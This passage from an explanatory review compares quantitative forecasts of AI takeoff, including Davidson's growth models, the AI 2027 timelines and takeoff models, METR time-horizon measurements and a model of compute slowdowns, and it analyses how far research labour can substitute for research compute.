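where $\delta$ is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, about 30 per cent. A better algorithm improves every existing chip at once, whereas a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips. Doubling $A$ therefore doubles effective compute immediately. If firms buy just enough to replace the chips they lose, doubling $F$ raises effective compute by only about 30 per cent after a year. The product form treats the two gains as equal, but for a developer who already owns most of the chips it will use, the software gain arrives sooner.

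Expanding hardware quickly is also disproportionately expensive in *GATE*, because factories and specialised equipment take time to build. The heat that computers produce limits physical compute to $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP a year, a figure based on 1 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Past that point, only software can increase effective compute.

The other successor, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), examines when these loops make growth explosive, meaning that it accelerates until the equations reach infinity at a finite date. It defines AI as the product of software quality, the number of chips and the quality of each chip. In every sector, AI and human labour combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, so the elasticity between them is 1, compared with two-thirds in the 2023 model. Software research uses compute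 only to run AI workers, with no separate role for experiments. Both changes remove a bottleneck and make explosive growth easier to reach.

In return, the condition for an explosion is short enough to check by hand. With the calibration in the 2025 version, it is approximately

$$f_{\text{software}} + 5 f_{\text{chips}} + f_{\text{goods}} + 0.5 f_{\text{other}} > 1$$

Each $f$ is the share of tasks that AI does in one of four sectors: software research, research on chip quality, the production of goods and services, and all other research. The coefficients mostly reflect how slowly returns to research diminish. Automating just over a fifth of chip research would be enough by itself. Automating all software research would be borderline, because the estimates behind its coefficient range from 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish to about 1.3 for other software.

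If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in the other three sectors, the left-hand side is 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 1.325. Freezing chip quality removes the 0.25 and leaves 1.075, which is still just above the threshold. With the Stockfish estimate of software returns, the total is 1.15 with chip research and 0.90 without it. Whether software can keep growth accelerating without better chips depends on which estimate is right.

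Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument to a general network of research sectors. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They also report that bottlenecks between tasks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, and it means much of the disagreement is about the speed of automation rather than substitution.

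### New paradigms as extra compute

The main limitation of the 2023 model is that it counts every kind of algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute. A small improvement to an existing training method and a new approach to AI both raise $A$. Like Cotra, Davidson assumes that the ideas of 2020 would have produced AGI with enough compute, so Yudkowsky's objection about methods that fail at every scale also applies to this model.

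Davidson partly defends the assumption. He defines the requirement with "2020 algorithms" as the compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained AGI after two to five years of experimenting with that much compute. This allows for more than running 2020 code on a bigger computer, because the experts could have found new methods in that time, including methods that work only at large scale. The assumption is therefore weaker than it first looks, but it is also harder to test, since nobody can say what those experts would have found.

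He was also unconvinced by arguments for sudden jumps, and gave a probability of about 6 per cent to a jump near the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The model leaves out such jumps, so he separately added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. He lengthened his other estimates by about 30 per cent to account for delays in using AI and for work such as gathering data, which the model also leaves out.

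This adjustment accounts for a new paradigm that arrives early and speeds everything up, but does little to account for the opposite case, in which existing methods stop short of AGI and nobody finds a replacement for decades. Davidson listed the need for new paradigms among the best arguments for a slow takeoff, but in his simulations he gave a 4 per cent probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used, down from Cotra's 10 per cent. *GATE* relies on the same measure and defends it with evidence that AI performance follows compute closely. That evidence supports the assumption for methods that already work, but it cannot show how much compute would replace a method that nobody has invented.

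## The AI 2027 forecasts (2025): adding yearly contributions from software and compute

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. The group also published a timelines forecast for the years before AI automates coding and a takeoff forecast for what follows. The forecasters estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, separated existing AI from each milestone, whereas Cotra and Davidson had estimated how much effective compute AI would need. They attributed half of the progress in 2024 to software and half to compute.

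Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, asked when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". Such a system does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times as fast. The company could also run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5 per cent of its compute. One of their two methods extrapolates the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete with a given reliability. The other starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds up the months AI would still need before it could cope with large codebases, vague instructions and other difficulties of real projects.

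In early 2025, the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need to do tasks that take ten working years, which is about 16 doublings in task length. He estimated that task length was doubling every 4.5 months, and at that rate the gap would take 73 months of progress to close. He gave a 45 per cent probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before and the total falls to 37 months.

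### The rule in the published code

The program converts months of progress into calendar months by averaging two speeds:

$$v = \frac{v_A + v_C}{2}$$

Here $v_A$ is the speed of software progress and $v_C$ is the speed at which training compute grows. Both equal 1 at the 2024 pace. At a speed of 1.5, each calendar month brings as much progress as a month and a half at the 2024 pace.

Software progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make software progress 8.5 times as fast as people could alone, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, Lifland's estimate makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

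Lifland and Jurkovic expected both inputs to grow more slowly if nobody had built a superhuman coder by about 2028. Companies would hire fewer researchers and could not keep increasing their spending so fast. Without any help from AI, the speeds would be:

| Period | Software | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2029 onwards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

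The code combines slower human progress with help from AI by taking the geometric mean of two extremes. In one, AI multiplies what people do, so halving human progress halves $v_A$. In the other, AI adds to what people do, so $v_A$ falls by 0.5. If AI would otherwise have doubled the speed of software progress, the extremes are 1 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is 1.22. From 2029, when compute also grows at half speed, the total rate of progress is 0.86, which is slower than in 2024 even with AI's help.

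In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in how the code interpolated AI's effect on software progress between the present and the milestone. If AI speeds up software 1.1-fold now and 8.5-fold at the milestone, the speedup halfway should be 1.87-fold, but the code used 3.06. With compute on trend, this error raises the total speed from 1.43 to 2.03. It made the median date about nine months earlier.

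### Where the software share came from

The even split between software and compute began as an assumption. In May 2025, Lifland raised the software share to 55 per cent after collecting estimates of how fast software had been improving. They disagreed widely:

| Evidence | Software progress |
|---|---|
| Compute needed to match older models at predicting text | 2.5–2.8 times a year |
| DeepSeek-V3 compared with GPT-4, which used about six times as much training compute | More than 2.8 times a year |
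| Compute needed to match older models on two general knowledge and science tests | 3–10 times a year |
| The same for mathematics and coding | More than 10 times a year |
| Successive Qwen models of similar training compute | 1–10 times a year |
| Improvements made after the main training run | About 10 times a year |
| A statistical attribution study | 5–40% of progress |
| Epoch AI's website | 35% of progress |
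| Informal estimate by Anson Ho, the study's first author | About 50% of progress |

Lifland rejected a much higher estimate of software progress, based on the price of running a model with a given level of performance, which had been falling about 40-fold a year. If price is proportional to a model's size, and developers increase training data in step with size, training compute varies with the square of the price. The compute needed to train a model to that level would then fall 1,600-fold a year. He thought most of this gain came from distillation, training small models for unusually long, and developers tailoring models to the tests. He excluded distillation because he wanted to know what drives progress in the largest models.

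Lifland had other doubts about the estimates he kept. The Qwen comparison rested on very few data points, and distillation might have inflated its result. He took the figure for improvements after the main training run "very lightly". The attribution study seemed to show software's share falling after 2017, but Ho told Lifland he had little confidence in that decline. Lifland also had no good data on the long, independent coding tasks that mattered most to his forecast, and suspected efficiency was improving faster on those tasks.

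From all this he settled on roughly fourfold progress a year. He then raised it to 6.3-fold because some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales, though he was "highly uncertain" about the size of this adjustment. For compute, measured trends ranged from about 4 to 5.3 times a year, and he chose 4.5. The software share is a ratio of logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 6.3}{\ln 6.3 + \ln 4.5} \approx 0.55$$

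The adjustment for scale raises software's share from 48 per cent to above half, but it represents gains that developers get only by also using more compute. If training runs stopped growing, part of this contribution would presumably disappear, yet the calculation counts all of it as software.

### What happens when compute growth stops

Suppose software and compute each contribute half of progress, and software starts to improve at twice its old speed while compute grows as before. The total speed is

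$$\frac{2 + 1}{2} = 1.5$$

If compute then stops growing, so that the largest training run stays the same size, the total is

$$\frac{2 + 0}{2} = 1$$

Progress returns to its old speed because the doubled software rate replaces the whole contribution from compute. Adding growth rates is the same as multiplying the quantities that grow, so this is again the product form of effective compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. For instance, if software and compute each used to grow 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grew about 20-fold. At double speed, software alone grows 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20-fold a year.

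With Lifland's later figures, faster software progress could still make up for slower compute growth, but it would be harder. He expected compute growth to fall from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031. To keep effective compute growing at its earlier rate of 28-fold a year, software would have to improve about 18-fold a year instead of 6.3-fold, which is nearly 1.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

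The rule doesn't show whether software could keep up that pace while compute stalled. In the April code, $v_A$ depends on the date and on how close AI has come to the milestone. A compute stall delays the milestone, and therefore AI's help with research, but the code doesn't include the direct slowdown from researchers being able to run fewer experiments. If that effect reduced software progress from twice its old speed to 1.4 times, total progress would run at 0.7 of its old speed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes software progress depend on experimental compute in this way, so slower compute growth also slows software progress.

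Under the additive rule, a compute stall matters less the faster software improves. Stopping compute growth halves total yearly progress if software improves at its old rate, but only lowers it from 13 to 12.5 times its old level if software improves 25 times as fast.

### Takeoff on fixed hardware

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not increase afterwards. They focused on software because better algorithms take effect sooner than better chips. For each later milestone, they estimated how many years people would need to reach it without AI help on fixed hardware, then how much AI would speed up the work.

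| Step | Years with people only (median) | Software speed-up from AI | Median date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | Rises from 5 to 25 | July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | Rises from 25 to 250 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | Rises from 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 |

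The first step involves four years of human work, which takes about 0.4 years if the work is sped up by a factor that rises steadily from 5 to 25. The simulated median is slightly shorter, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a 15 per cent probability that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

These speed-up estimates take limited research compute into account. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times faster, but the authors expected only a fivefold gain in research because experiments still take time to run. For the superhuman researcher, they used informal surveys. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60 per cent of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for researchers at leading companies, whose work uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22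 per cent for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own time, so they make progress about seven times as fast (30 × 0.22). Adjusting for more copies, greater skill and less diversity brought the figure to about 25.

This is weak evidence for a number that determines the speed of the whole takeoff. It also describes a company whose compute has followed the projected trend. If compute fell short of the trend before 2027, each AI researcher would have fewer experiments to run, but the forecast speed-up would still be 25.

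In response to the objection that compute is the dominant driver of AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that training and experiments need it, but thought that better researchers could do much more with the same amount. In a survey of eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cited the high pay of top researchers and the steady improvement of AI at a fixed compute cost, though they conceded that distillation explains part of that improvement. The survey supports their view that skill can replace experiments within the range of human skill, but whether this holds for AI researchers far above that range is a guess.

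The survey also doesn't settle whether good ideas can come from small experiments. In *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson writes that a central disagreement about the AI 2027 takeoff is whether the important algorithmic advances carry over from small models to large ones. If developers can see an advance's benefit only at large scale, fixed hardware limits how many such advances they can find. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* calls this argument suggestive but its evidence shaky.

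### Disputes over the yearly rates

The timelines model assumes that after 2028, compute and algorithms both keep improving exponentially at half their earlier rates. *Comments on AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called this implausible. The critique takes half the rate to mean that compute grows 2.35-fold a year, half of 4.7. The code instead halves the number of doublings per year, so 4.7-fold growth would become about 2.2-fold.

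Lifland's May schedule slowed compute growth further, to 1.55-fold, and cut the growth of the research workforce from 50 per cent a year to 10 per cent. The new compute schedule left the median of the time-horizon method unchanged and moved the median of the RE-Bench method by only two months. The updated medians were February 2029 and March 2030, so about half of the simulated futures had reached a superhuman coder before the slowdown took full effect. On the faster curve, all remaining doublings take a total of 45 months of progress from March 2025, however long a time horizon the milestone requires. Even without help from AI, they are complete by December 2028, so a compute slowdown that starts in 2029 comes too late to affect futures on that curve.

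The forecast is more sensitive to the speed of software progress than to the compute schedule. A critic who read the code objected that compute grows at a set rate while software accelerates, which makes the forecast depend heavily on an assumed speed-up from AI. One reply was that the underlying trend already includes past growth in compute, and that the faster curve reflects a belief about how effective compute translates into longer time horizons. A participant in the same discussion then reran Lifland's version of the RE-Bench method with no AI speed-up before the arrival of the superhuman coder, and the median moved from around the start of 2029 to March 2031. That two-year shift is far larger than the effect of the compute schedule, so the critic was right that the forecast depends heavily on the assumed speed-up.

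In his May update, Lifland responded to feedback of this kind by combining labour and compute into "research effort" and assuming, as Davidson had, that each doubling of total effort yields the same amount of software progress. This had the largest effect of any change he made, moving the median 13 months later for the time-horizon method and eight months later for the RE-Bench method.

### Research compute in the later model

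The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, replaced both forecasts with a single model. It still extrapolates time horizons, but against effective compute instead of the calendar. Software now improves through experiments, which need compute as well as labour. With Lifland's median values, a superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. The original time-horizon method gave January 2027 on its faster curve, which is the closest comparison. The group attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

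| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and in the human workforce | 1 year |
| Research compute added as an input to software progress | 1 year |

In the original model, AI that permanently doubled the pace of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Part of the two-year delay comes from replacing this assumption with diminishing returns like those in Davidson's model.

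In the new model, a stall in compute slows progress by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. The forecasters think the shortage of experiments could be overcome mainly through better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with the same compute. Automated coding helps less and less, because even code that AI writes instantly can't run until chips are available.

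In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the new model's median values, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving, so software progress would not keep accelerating by itself. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations.

Unlike in the earlier takeoff forecast, compute in the new model keeps growing after AI automates coding. This makes very slow takeoffs less likely, since more hardware can sustain progress when software improvements alone would stall. The lower estimate for taste makes very fast takeoffs less likely too. The model gives a 38 per cent probability to a takeoff at least as fast as the median of the 2025 forecast.

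Lifland adjusted the results by hand for two responses that the model leaves out. AI might automate chip design and manufacturing, which would relieve the hardware shortage. Companies with abundant AI labour might also shift to research that needs fewer experiments. This would substitute labour for compute in a way that a fixed relation between the two inputs doesn't capture. Lifland raised the probability of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from 43 to 60 per cent, mainly because AI might automate chip production.

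The group revised the model again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which combines three methods for predicting when coding will be fully automated. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the methods, and the forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible. The group also judged that AI had been progressing about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as AI 2027 predicted.

In the product $A \times C$, a software improvement counts immediately. The main change for the takeoff is that the improvement now has no effect on what AI can do until a company has used it in a training run, which takes time and compute. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, even if AI researchers can find new algorithms quickly.

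## Forecasting under a compute slowdown (2025): software that depends on hardware

In the original AI 2027 timelines model, slower compute growth does not directly slow software research. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assumed almost the opposite in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where only the compute available for experiments limits software progress. They used this assumption to forecast how much a compute slowdown would delay AI.

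One practical reason to expect such a slowdown is that bigger expansions take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can rent chips almost immediately, but that a \$3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build and a new \$300 billion chip factory takes four to five years.

### METR's time horizon

Like Lifland and Jurkovic, the paper forecasts the time horizon, a measure that comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It mainly uses the 50 per cent horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks,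 ran each model about eight times on each one, and fitted a curve for the probability of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $H$ is the model's time horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When $t$ equals $H$, the probability of success is one half. Horizons at 80 per cent reliability were four to six times shorter, so a model with a two-hour horizon could reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to about 25 minutes.

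The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people who are new to the project, and models usually finish much faster. When METR tested its own coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A one-month horizon therefore means roughly a month of work for a new hire, and only on tasks a computer can score. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

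### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

The derivation starts by assuming that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, $A \times C$. If $g$ stands for a continuous growth rate, then

$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. The second assumption is Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithmic progress with research labour left out:

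$$\dot A = \theta A^{1-\beta} K^{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\,\frac{K^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

$K$ is research compute, and a positive $\beta$ means that software gets harder to improve as it advances, as in Davidson's model. Progress speeds up when software is improving slowly, because $K^{\lambda}$ then grows faster than $A^{\beta}$, and slows down when software is improving quickly. The growth rate of software settles where the two terms grow at the same rate, $\lambda g_K = \beta g_A$, so $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_K$.

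Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also assume that training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, $g$. Substituting into the first equation gives

$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth as long as $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ don't change. In the model, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constants. The argument for a constant $\gamma$ is that both compute and horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible under the equation only if $\gamma$ didn't change.

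In an illustrative case, compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve 3.5-fold, and the horizon doubles every seven months. Effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, compute only doubles each year. Algorithms then improve about 1.9-fold, effective compute grows 3.7-fold, and the horizon doubles every 14 months. Going from a two-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours would take 7.4 years instead of 3.7. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold regardless, as the AI 2027 rule implies, the horizon would double every nine and a half months and the same increase would take about five years.

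If compute stopped growing, the formula would predict no further progress. This is too pessimistic at first, because in the underlying equation researchers keep finding improvements on fixed hardware, though more and more slowly. The paper leaves out such transitions because they last only months when compute is growing fast.

### The Llama and Qwen test

If $\gamma$ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models trained with the same algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from scores on existing benchmarks.

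The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute raised this to 95 per cent. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

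This slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A doubling every 207 days means that horizons grow 3.4-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 15-fold a year. If training compute grows 4- to 5-fold, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 3 to 3.7. The paper estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, close to earlier measurements, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

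The largest models fall slightly below the line, and a curve that allows for diminishing returns fits a little better. The paper doesn't call the result decisive, because it tests only two families. A more basic limitation is that the test covers only the step from effective compute to time horizon. Algorithms stay the same within each family, so the results cannot show whether better algorithms depend on compute. The lines would be just as straight if algorithms improved at a fixed yearly rate regardless of hardware.

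### The projection from OpenAI's plans

For the forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025. They extended it with the company's projections to 2030, which the news site The Information had reported in September 2025, and assumed compute would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the compute a dollar buys would keep increasing at its past rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

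| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50 per cent reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50 per cent reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 per cent reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50 per cent reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after 2028. On the old trend, going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about 14 months. In the projection it takes two years longer, which implies that horizons grow only a little over a third as fast as before during this step. The last row uses the curve fitted to the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data. On this curve, each further gain needs more compute than the last, so a compute shortage causes a longer delay.

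### Two series that grew together

The claim that slower compute growth would slow software progress is the weak point. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but OpenAI's staff also grew, and researchers had six more years to think. One forecaster may believe that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year because compute grew fourfold a year, while another may believe that they would have improved at that rate anyway. The two views fit the history equally well, and their forecasts differ only once compute growth slows.

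Useful evidence on this question would have to come from a break in steady growth, such as a laboratory whose research compute stalled while its staff and training runs kept growing. The paper calls its compute-only assumption contestable, describes the OpenAI scenario as mainly illustrative, and says that the relationship may not hold after 2025.

An appendix answers the objection about staff by adding labour to the research equation in Cobb–Douglas form, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on research compute, and setting $\lambda/\beta$ to 0.95. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50. According to the appendix, a company short of money for chips would probably also hire more slowly, which would bring the result back towards 50 per cent.

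### AI systems as research labour

Labour makes so little difference in that calculation because the number of human staff grows slowly. With the same figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep horizons on their old trend. No company could hire that fast, but AI systems might supply the labour.

The main model leaves out labour, so it excludes this possibility, and with it a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say their forecast is conditional on there being no such explosion, or valid only until one begins.

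However, AI researchers also run on chips, so their numbers depend on compute. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to compute multiplied by software efficiency. In the appendix's equation, software then settles at a growth rate about 2.6 times that of compute. Progress is much faster, but halving compute growth still halves it. An explosion would require labour's weight multiplied by $\lambda/\beta$ to exceed 1, and the product is 0.64. Software growth could therefore still be proportional to compute growth after full automation, but not during the transition, when AI taking over the work would produce a burst of extra progress. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and research compute, which is disputed.

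### Time horizons in 2026

Time horizons have grown faster than the 2019–2025 trend. A chart by Poleg, based on a 2026 file of METR's results, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, compared with 188 days for the whole series. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released from 2024 onwards.

A doubling every 129 days makes horizons grow about sevenfold a year. With the slope from Llama and Qwen, that would require effective compute to grow 75-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold, algorithms would have had to improve about 17-fold a year, which is five times the paper's central estimate but within its wide interval. Newer training methods may instead raise horizons by more than that slope predicts. Unless compute growth also sped up, the ratio between the two growth rates was not constant.

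The faster trend moves the forecast earlier and shortens the delays. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it reaches one working month in August 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

It is unclear how reliable the newest time-horizon measurements are. METR has warned since May 2026, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would seem to speed up as models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range,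 even if the underlying improvement was steady.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in the completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A shift of that size is about 1.2 doublings, or eight months at the old pace and nearly two years at the pace projected after 2028.

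METR extended its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially on longer tasks, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

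Company data also suggest that AI's time horizons are shorter on real research than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. If Naam is right, AI will take on month-long research projects later than the benchmark suggests, regardless of how fast compute grows.

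### OpenAI's larger budget

OpenAI's spending plans have grown since the paper appeared. The company gave investors a target of \$600 billion in February 2026 and a figure of \$856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said \$600bn for compute. July's deck says \$856bn*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive \$278 billion cash burn through 2030* says the larger sum covers all computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, including what OpenAI needs to serve its customers.

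If research and training compute rose by the same proportion, it would be 43 per cent above the February plan. Horizons and compute grew at almost the same rate in OpenAI's history, so horizons would be roughly 43 per cent longer, or half a doubling. Milestones would arrive three or four months earlier if horizons doubled at the old pace, and about ten months earlier if they doubled at the slower one.

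A bigger total doesn't remove the slowdown, because the model depends on how fast compute grows from year to year. According to figures reposted on the blog Instapundit, in *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, OpenAI would spend just over \$25 billion on model training in 2026 and \$121 billion on research compute in 2028, then only slightly more in 2029 and less in 2030. These figures are second-hand, but they show the same flattening the paper assumed. If spending were flat and each dollar bought 40 per cent more compute every year, compute would grow by 40 per cent a year, which on a logarithmic scale is about a quarter as fast as quadrupling every year.

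OpenAI may also spend less than it plans. Yang (2026), in a Chinese-language report for DoNews, cites a Bernstein analyst who estimates that the company's disclosed contracts total \$614 billion by 2030 and says that delays or cancellations could reduce the amount. Larger plans bring the dates forward by some months, but most of the projected delay remains.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

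The strongest evidence against the compute-only assumption comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to the use of AI in research.

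The compute-only model can explain this only through faster growth in research compute. If benchmark scores rise in line with the logarithm of effective compute, and $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.95, that growth would have to jump from fourfold a year to about fiftyfold. Even at the low end of METR's interval, it would have to reach about 17-fold a year. Such growth is hard to believe, and more research labour is a simpler explanation.

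Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labour it would take to double the yearly rate of AI progress. Part of each year's progress comes from training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally, that takes four to nine times as much research labour, and by now perhaps ten times, since the easiest improvements are gone. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

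Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no serious shortage of compute for experiments in the next 12 months, but it warned that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times, as Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI, whose history the slowdown model uses, reports a much smaller change. Its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

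Anthropic's research also sped up while its compute was still growing. If labour and research compute are complements, the same increase in AI labour would achieve much less at a company whose compute had stalled.

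## Estimating whether researchers can replace research compute

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour. Once AI systems can do research, better software lets the same chips run more of them, so a company's research labour can grow very fast while its hardware stays fixed. Research keeps speeding up if the extra labour can replace experiments, but otherwise the new researchers mostly wait for compute to run them.

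### The ceiling on fixed compute

Take the CES function for research effort, give compute and labour equal weight, and hold compute at 1:

$$F = \left[0.5 + 0.5\,L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

With ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), this simplifies to $2L/(L+1)$. A hundredfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 200/101, or about 1.98, and even unlimited labour would only double it. With ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2), the same rise multiplies research effort by $(0.5 + 0.5 \times 10)^2$, or about 30, and effort can grow without limit as labour increases.

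| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Million-fold | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

For any σ below 1, the ceiling with equal weights is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. It rises steeply as σ approaches 1, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.83 matters about as much in practice as whether the true value is above or below 1.

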